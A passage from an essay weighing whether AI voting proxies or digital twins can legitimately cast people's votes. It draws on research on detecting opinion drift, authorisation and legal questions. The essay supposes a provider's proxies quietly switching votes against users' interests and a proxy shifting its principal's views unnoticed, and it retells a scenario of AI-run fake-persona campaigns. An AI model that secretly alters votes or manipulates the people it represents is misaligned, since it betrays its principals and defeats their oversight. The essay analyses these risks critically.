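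Each case calls for a different response. After a misreading, similar opinions probably need correcting too, whereas the clinic's move should change only future votes. If the statement persuaded her, it may be worth checking whether its claims were true.

Low and colleagues suggest asking users, when they revise an opinion, whether the agent got it wrong or they have changed their minds. This would be easy to do and would help. But Irene would have to remember accurately what she thought in March, and she would have no good way to report that the proxy had changed her mind without her noticing. Few Habermolt users ever revise an opinion, so most of the log would also be empty.

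### Asking without showing the proxy's answer

A provider can learn more by asking principals for their opinions on randomly chosen issues without showing them the proxy's answers. This measures how far the proxy and the person differ at that time, including errors that Irene would never have looked for. If the provider asks some questions on three occasions, it can use Kiley and Vaisey's method to estimate how much of the change in opinion across all its users is lasting.

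A provider will have much more trouble working out which users changed. Keskintürk and colleagues simulated surveys modelled on three real ones, so that they knew who had really changed their views, and then tried to identify those people from their answers. With three interviews per person, they found a median of 43 per cent of the people who had changed on marijuana and 36 per cent on abortion. With 17 rounds of questions over 34 weeks, they found 61 per cent on immigration spending. They also knew exactly how many people had changed and by how much, which no provider would know.

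The same answers can also fit very different accounts of how people changed. For marijuana, Keskintürk and colleagues kept the 911 of a million simulations that came closest to the real data. In some, many people had changed a little, and in others a few had changed a lot. A provider might want to send the first group a short reminder and give the second a new interview, but it couldn't tell from the data which group it had.

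Frequent questions can also change the answers. Kiley and Vaisey note that taking part in a survey may prompt people to form firmer views or look for information. Others may repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent, even if their views have changed. A monthly quiz about the old town could give Irene an opinion she wouldn't otherwise have had.

Blind questioning, which hides the proxy's latest answer from Irene, also can't recover her earlier view if a year of reading the proxy's explanations has already changed it. The provider would need to record her view on each issue before the proxy comments on it, then compare how her views change on issues where the proxy explains its answers and on issues where it doesn't.

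Suppose a town's proxies and principals disagree on 2,000 answers. The proxies explain their reasons for a random half and give no reasons for the rest. Six months later, principals answer blind questions and have moved to the proxy's position on 250 of the 1,000 explained answers and 100 of the 1,000 unexplained ones. The explanations then account for about 150 changes, but no one could say which of the 250 they were. Any one person would also have too few disagreements to test her own proxy reliably.

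The experiment would measure how much the explanations influenced people, but not whether people should welcome that influence. Irene might come to support the closure because her proxy pointed out the annex, in which case she has learned something true. But she might also have given in to three dozen claims she had no time to check, and may have learned very little. Her answer to the blind question would be the same in both cases.

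## Whether an accurate proxy's vote should count as the person's own

Assume now that developers solve all of these problems. Irene's proxy casts exactly the vote she would have cast on every question, and it keeps up with her when she changes her mind. No existing twin comes close, but the assumption helps to show whether anything besides accuracy separates a prediction from a vote. Supporters of proxies rarely spell out the argument for treating the two alike. It seems to go like this:

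1. People have preferences on issues before they consider them.
2. A proxy can know these preferences.
3. A preference that somebody knows has the same claim to count as a vote that somebody casts.
4. The person keeps control of the proxy.
5. So the proxy's vote should count as the person's own.

Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes the view of politics behind this argument, which philosophers call aggregative democracy. On this view, a political system should measure people's preferences accurately, combine them fairly and satisfy them. By that standard, a ballot is a rather poor measure. Lechterman discusses "data democracy", the writer Jamie Susskind's idea of supplementing or replacing votes with data about people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates. With such data, nobody would need to ask Irene anything. Defenders of personal proxies avoid that result only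 by adding the claim about control.

### Preferences that don't exist yet

Irene cared about her Thursday drive long before anyone proposed closing the old town, so her view of the closure was fairly predictable. She may have no view about a tram line in a district she never visits. Schneier and Sanders argue in their AI Frontiers excerpt that people create political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so a proxy would have no preference to discover before that process. Revel and Pénigaud, who examine computational methods for finding common ground, also emphasise that the context of a decision shapes what people prefer. Deliberative democrats add that preferences need testing because, in Lechterman's summary, the public exchange of reasons helps people separate impulses and prejudices from what they want on reflection.

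Irene's view after a discussion would depend on whom she talked to. A defender can reply that a perfect proxy could predict that view too, but it could predict the result of every possible conversation and still have no basis for choosing one. Going to a meeting would settle which conversation Irene has, but if everybody sends a proxy, there is no meeting to predict, and whoever designs the simulated one has to decide who speaks.

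This objection is weaker when a proxy's vote is compared with ordinary votes rather than ideal ones, because many people vote after reading only a leaflet, or nothing, and officials count their ballots in full. It also has little force when someone's view is already settled. People probably have preferences beforehand on some issues but not others, and a proxy's yes or no looks the same in both cases.

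Even where a preference exists, a proxy might fail to identify it. Lechterman points out that binge-watching, trolling and impulse buying may reveal people's vices more than their values. That problem disappears if we assume the proxy predicts votes perfectly, but people may also answer strategically. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to study how people choose what to reveal to their AI proxies. If the city averages everyone's answers, Irene may tell her proxy to say 1 hour when she wants 5. A proxy that answered 5 would match her preference better but disobey her instruction, which is an act of hers as well as evidence of what she wants.

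### Losing the habit of politics

Schneier and Sanders worry most about what happens after years of delegation. If proxies argue among themselves and then report the result, people lose practice in arguing. They may also come to believe the proxy's account of their preferences and lose their own convictions, which could push them towards extreme views or entrench political parties. Schneier and Sanders suggest that people may not mind forgetting how to drive a car, just as few now know how to handle a horse and buggy, but they probably would mind forgetting how to do democracy while AI passed all the laws. Bad politics may be harder to notice than a bad ride, because noticing it takes some political skill.

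A proxy could remain 100 per cent accurate while the person it votes for has fewer and fewer opinions for it to match. Suppose Irene stops following local politics because her proxy takes care of it, and five years later she has no opinion about the tram. A perfect proxy would then have to abstain or tick whichever box she would have ticked without thinking.

There is little evidence that AI proxies would make people disengage from politics. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, notes that there is little discussion of disengagement caused by AI in policy decisions, because no such system exists. He draws a parallel with proposals to choose legislators by lot, under which people with no direct role may lose the motivation to stay informed. But most citizens already have no direct role in most decisions. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* argues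 that many of them have accepted this as inevitable, which primes them to give up judgement even on moral questions.

Proxies might therefore have less civic skill to erode than critics fear, though people who already defer to others may also be the quickest to stop checking how their proxies vote. A trial could give some residents proxies and others a good voting guide, then compare the two groups' knowledge and meeting attendance two years later.

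### Voting as an act

The claim that a known preference counts like a cast vote is the weakest step in the argument. A bank may know that Irene will accept its loan, but she owes it nothing until she signs. Even if twelve jurors would certainly convict, there is no verdict until they deliver one. Signing a loan or delivering a verdict creates rights or duties for other people, which merely knowing what someone would do cannot.

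Slater gives the example of an assistant who, without being asked, arranges a meeting or orders furniture that the employer would have requested later. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even though she gets exactly what she wanted. If she had told the assistant to make such decisions, the assistant wouldn't have wronged her. Slater thinks she might still feel something was missing, because she hadn't made the decision herself.

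Slater extends the point to a whole society by imagining an AI called Landru, named after a computer in *Star Trek*. Landru uses data from the entire population to propose policies that people generally agree are far better than those politicians produce. After a politician ignores its advice with bad results, citizens vote in a referendum to follow it automatically. Slater assumes that the policies are good and that a fully informed public would favour them. He argues that the society has still lost some of its autonomy, because it no longer authorises its laws. He would let AI help write policies as long as the community authorises them, perhaps by a vote, and can understand what it is authorising.

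Some philosophers whom Lechterman discusses also connect democracy with self-determination. If laws don't result from people's own agency, people may feel alienated from the world those laws create, even if it suits them. Lechterman finds it unclear how much weight this concern deserves, since many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to the use of "democratic" to describe a project that trained AI to find a mechanism most people would prefer, because democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy.

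Voting also carries some responsibility. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) defends personal voting agents but concedes that people may answer capriciously when they are asked only for an opinion and bear no responsibility for the consequences. A proxy could make this worse by letting Irene blame the software for a vote she would have cast herself. However, ordinary voters in a secret ballot don't have to answer to anyone either. The objection seems stronger against proxies for members of parliament, who are supposed to defend their votes in public.

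The best reply to these objections is that people can delegate an act. Britain and France let voters appoint another person to cast their ballots, and those ballots count as the voters' own. Irene's act would then be appointing her proxy. But both countries limit how many voters one person may act for, so they are a poor precedent for a company whose model votes for a million people. Proxy voting also requires the voter's consent, which a prediction can't supply.

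### An accurate twin without permission and a fallible one with it

Imagine a company has secretly built a twin of Irene from data it bought. The twin always votes as she would, and the town counts its votes. Irene finds out when the clerk at the polling station tells her she has already voted.

Irene hasn't voted, even though the result is exactly what it would have been if she had. If a vote is only a report of a preference, she has nothing to complain about except perhaps the use of her data. But someone who signs her name on a cheque she would have written is still a forger. In practice, the town also can't check the twin's accuracy without asking Irene what she thinks, and it could have asked her in the first place.

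Suppose Irene sets up a proxy herself, knowing that it votes as she would nine times in ten. It votes on ten questions a year, shows her each vote a week before the count, and stops whenever she tells it to. One year it votes for the swimming pool, which she opposes, and she misses the notice. The vote misrepresents her but still seems to be hers, roughly as a lawyer's mistake can bind a client who chose that lawyer.

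So accuracy doesn't give a proxy authority, and an authorised proxy can keep its authority despite some errors. A similar distinction arises in medicine, over whether a correct prediction of an incapacitated patient's wishes should settle the treatment. It is harder to say how many errors are acceptable. If Irene's proxy were right on only half of yes-or-no questions, it would be no more accurate than a coin toss. She may still be entitled to authorise it, since nobody can stop her from deciding her own vote by coin toss in the polling booth.

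But Irene can only waive her own claim to accurate representation. Her neighbours must also live with the result, and they haven't agreed to her proxy's mistakes. Even if every voter in the earlier example of traffic plans A and B had agreed to a fallible twin, the less popular plan would still have won. A town that allows fallible proxies therefore needs its own limit on errors, even if every voter is content with their own proxy.

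### Control that nobody uses

Supporters of augmented democracy emphasize people's control over their agents. Gudiño-Rosero distinguishes augmented democracy from proposals for AI politicians because each agent is "controlled by its own human". Lavi would let the owner decide how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in.

In practice, people may rarely do either, as Habermolt's users showed. Irene's silence wouldn't prove she approved of her proxy's votes. At 87 bills a week, she would authorise about 4,500 votes a year with a single signature and never hear about most of them.

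Defenders can point out that elected representatives work the same way. One ballot for a member of Congress covers thousands of bills, and no voter follows them all. Control can also be valuable when it goes unused. If Irene grants a power of attorney, her ability to revoke it gives the holder a reason to behave, even if she never uses it. But this assumes that somebody would notice misconduct. Members of Congress cast most important votes in public, and journalists and opponents watch them. Irene's proxy has only Irene to watch it, particularly if its votes are secret.

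Slater argues that people can't authorise a decision unless they are sufficiently informed about it. If that means understanding every bill, a proxy wouldn't spare them the work of following legislation, and most voters couldn't authorise a human representative either. Under a less demanding standard, Irene could authorise her proxy to vote on particular subjects for a limited time, such as transport until next June. She would need to understand roughly how it had handled transport before renewing its authority.

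It also matters whether people are enrolled by default. If a town enrolled everyone and let people opt out, turnout would rise greatly on paper, but a resident who never opened the letter about it would be in nearly the same position as someone whose twin the company built in secret. If people had to opt in, many would go unrepresented, but each proxy would vote only for someone who had chosen to have one.

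### What proxies would replace

The case against proxies is less convincing if it compares them with an ideal that few democracies meet. Schneier and Sanders describe how elections are decided by a few key issues, after which the winner claims a mandate for everything else. Representatives infer what voters want on other issues from polls, social media and conversations with a few constituents. They are also predicting preferences, usually with less information about each person than a proxy would have. Party programmes are crude bundles of positions too, and participants in the Brazilian experiment didn't always keep to them.

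Many people never take part. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) attributes some abstention to low engagement, low digital literacy or low trust in democratic processes. Schneier and Sanders add that less affluent groups often participate less, and that equal access to proxies could reduce this gap. For someone who works nights and never gets to the polls, a proxy that is right nine times in ten may be much better than no vote.

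But it matters why the person abstains. Someone who distrusts the process may be refusing to take part, and a proxy that votes anyway overrides that choice. Someone with poor digital skills may want a vote but be less able to notice when her proxy gets her views wrong.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-way tension among broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality, in which strengthening one often weakens the others. An assembly of 150 people can discuss a traffic plan properly, but it leaves out nearly everyone else. Critics who want all three from proxies are asking for something that existing institutions also struggle to provide.

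Representatives do more than predict opinions, though. Lechterman notes that they negotiate, draw on experts and exercise judgement, and that competition for votes in principle makes them equally accountable to all their constituents. Replacing representatives with proxies could bring laws closer to public opinion but make the laws worse.

Public support for AI in politics does little to settle whether a proxy's vote should count as the person's own. In a 2021 survey by IE University that Lechterman cites, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. But Gudiño-Rosero reports that support for an "AI mayor" in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, fell in later elections, to 516 votes in 2022. People may like the idea more in a survey than on a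 ballot. Both examples concern AI politicians, which people may judge differently from their own proxies.

The advisory first round that Gersbach and Martinelli propose avoids much of the objection, because Irene still casts the vote herself. *AI preference prediction and policy making* (Lim and Savulescu, 2026) distinguishes using AI to learn about public preferences from using it as part of the decision procedure. Revel and Pénigaud similarly see a role for AI in discovering possible agreements but warn against using it to enable binding decisions. Someone who defends proxies only as a source of advice doesn't need to claim that a known preference counts like a vote. The advice may still sway people, though, and they may gradually stop thinking for themselves.

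### Lazar and Manuali's case for keeping models out

Lazar and Manuali argue that language models that summarise opinions, combine them, or represent voters by predicting their preferences should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. Their reasons don't depend on the models' current error rates.

They argue in part that some components of democracy are valuable for more than the results they produce, so automating them can destroy that additional value even if the results are good. If it matters that citizens themselves take part in deciding how to live together, a machine can't take part for them, however accurately it predicts their choices. This is close to Slater's argument about authorisation.

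Lazar and Manuali also argue that because people have competing interests, deep moral differences and unequal power, they need fair and transparent procedures for reaching decisions that the losers can accept. They fear that language models will supplant those procedures. Anyone can understand how a ballot count works, and observers can repeat it. If proxies approve the closure by 5,200 votes to 4,800, the losing side may ask whether 201 of the winning votes were mistakes, enough to reverse the result, and nobody could answer without asking the voters. The losers could have the same doubt even if the proxies were perfect, because they would have to take that perfection on trust.

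An audit sample would provide some public evidence, but a result this close would usually require an ordinary vote as well. The objection is therefore strongest in close votes, where democracies most need a procedure that people accept. It is weaker in a DAO or a shareholder vote, because members who distrust the process can sell their tokens or shares more easily than Irene can leave her town.

Lazar and Manuali do see good uses for language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups with common concerns and hold leaders to account. Irene could ask a model to explain the closure plan or to find other people who drive relatives to the clinic. But the boundary between formal and informal isn't always clear, since an official first round of twins' votes is part of a formal referendum even though it decides nothing.

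### Altman's warning about faster referendums

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), the political scientist David Altman raises a related concern, though his main subject is citizen-initiated votes rather than digital twins. These include popular initiatives, which let citizens put a proposal on the ballot, and referendums on new or existing laws. Altman regards them as "safety valves" that can make governments more responsive. He worries that generative AI will make them cheap and frequent by drafting laws, organising campaigns and tailoring persuasion to each voter, while weakening the public discussion and civil society that make their results legitimate.

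Altman illustrates this with an invented European country in 2029. An AI system funded by opaque networks detects public anxiety about immigration and drafts an initiative for mass deportations. It runs the signature campaign in days and fills online forums with posts from fake mothers, soldiers and factory workers. The measure passes with 58 per cent of the vote. Citizens proposed the law and voted on it, as the rules require, but a constitutional crisis and violent protests follow. Journal of Democracy's *AI's Democracy Dilemma* quotes his fear of a system "more plebiscitary than deliberative, more efficient than legitimate".

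The scenario illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how likely it is. If AI multiplies the number of ballots, people will have more reason to delegate their votes to proxies, and delegation removes another source of delay. A perfect copy of Irene also wouldn't protect her vote from fake neighbours, because they would persuade it whenever they would persuade her. A proxy that resisted the campaign would have to depart from her judgement, and somebody would then have to decide which campaigns it should resist.

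Altman contrasts these "Automated Plebiscites" with a future of "Augmented Deliberation". His remedies include watermarks on AI-generated material, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms. democracy.community's *Will AI Produce a Permanent Plebiscite?* also mentions a cooling-off period, which seems the most useful remedy for proxies because software can vote in seconds but people need time to notice and discuss a proposal. Lavi, who also worries about populism, suggests separate procedures for different levels of legislation, so that a swing in opinion can't easily change basic constitutional principles.

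### Whose interests a proxy serves

Irene's control over her proxy also depends on the company that runs it. Schneier and Sanders say proxies won't work if they are biased towards the views of the corporation that built them. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists the concentration of authority in model providers as one way AI could damage institutions. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation in ways that serve democracy.

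A small bias in the proxies could change the result of a vote. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a tax on data centres, with 5,100 in favour and 4,900 against. One company runs 6,000 of the proxies and switches 2 per cent of their votes, or 120, from yes to no. The tax then fails by 4,980 to 5,020. Each of the company's customers has, on average, only a 1 in 50 chance of having their vote switched, and any who notice will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

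A legal duty of loyalty would require the provider to put its users' interests ahead of its own. The American law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding sensitive personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties resembling those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. The duty could at least require a voting proxy's provider to disclose its interest in the data-centre tax and leave that vote to Irene. A breach would be hard to prove, because an outsider can't easily tell a disloyal vote from a bad prediction.

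Auditors could test for bias by setting up proxies for invented people with known opinions and checking how those proxies voted on issues that affected the provider. They wouldn't need access to any real person's file. The test might miss bias if the provider recognised the test accounts, so these would have to look like ordinary customers' accounts.

Privacy is harder to protect, since a good proxy needs to know a lot about the person it represents. Lavi replies that armies and banks protect their secrets online, and that people value political privacy less than they used to. She also thinks anonymity may become unnecessary once power is widely distributed. These replies are not very reassuring, because Irene doesn't have an army's security budget, and people who post some of their opinions haven't agreed to reveal the rest. Even in a country with no powerful ruler, Irene may need protection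 from a landlord or employer.

Access to good proxies could also be unequal. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse deals and mostly didn't seem to notice. A richer voter might have a proxy that knew more about her and made fewer mistakes. Lechterman warns that direct democracy, automated or not, may favour people with more education, free time or motivation, and those people would probably also train their proxies better. A public provider could give everyone the same model, but then the government would run the software that votes on its own proposals.

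Lavi considers power the most serious obstacle. Setting up her system would require leaders willing to organise it and then give up their own power, which she calls almost paradoxical. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that even a slight chance of success makes the model worth developing, since nobody will ever use it if nobody develops it. That may justify research but not binding votes, because a badly controlled system could leave citizens with less power than they have now. Lavi also points to open-source AI, which would let people run proxies without a large company, although someone would still have to train the underlying model.

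### What the law covers

Recent American election legislation on AI mostly targets people who use it to deceive voters or impersonate politicians. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Maryland became the 30th state with a law on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. The law took effect on 1 June 2026. In Congress, the proposed FAIR Elections Act of 2026 aims to prevent AI from enabling mass voter suppression, according to the Office of Senator Merkley's *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026). Whether a voter may delegate casting her ballot to software that imitates her is a different legal question.

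Contract law has accepted automated agents for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. Irene's purchase of a wheelchair could therefore bind her although she never saw the final offer. This rule doesn't help much with voting, because a contract mainly binds the people who agreed to it, while a vote helps to bind everyone else.

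Rules about disclosure are less settled. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a failed Illinois bill that would have required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system that might reasonably pass for a human. The bill was meant to protect people dealing with a company's agent, but a seller dealing with Irene's agent may also want to know whether he is bargaining with her or with software, and who is responsible if the software makes a false promise.
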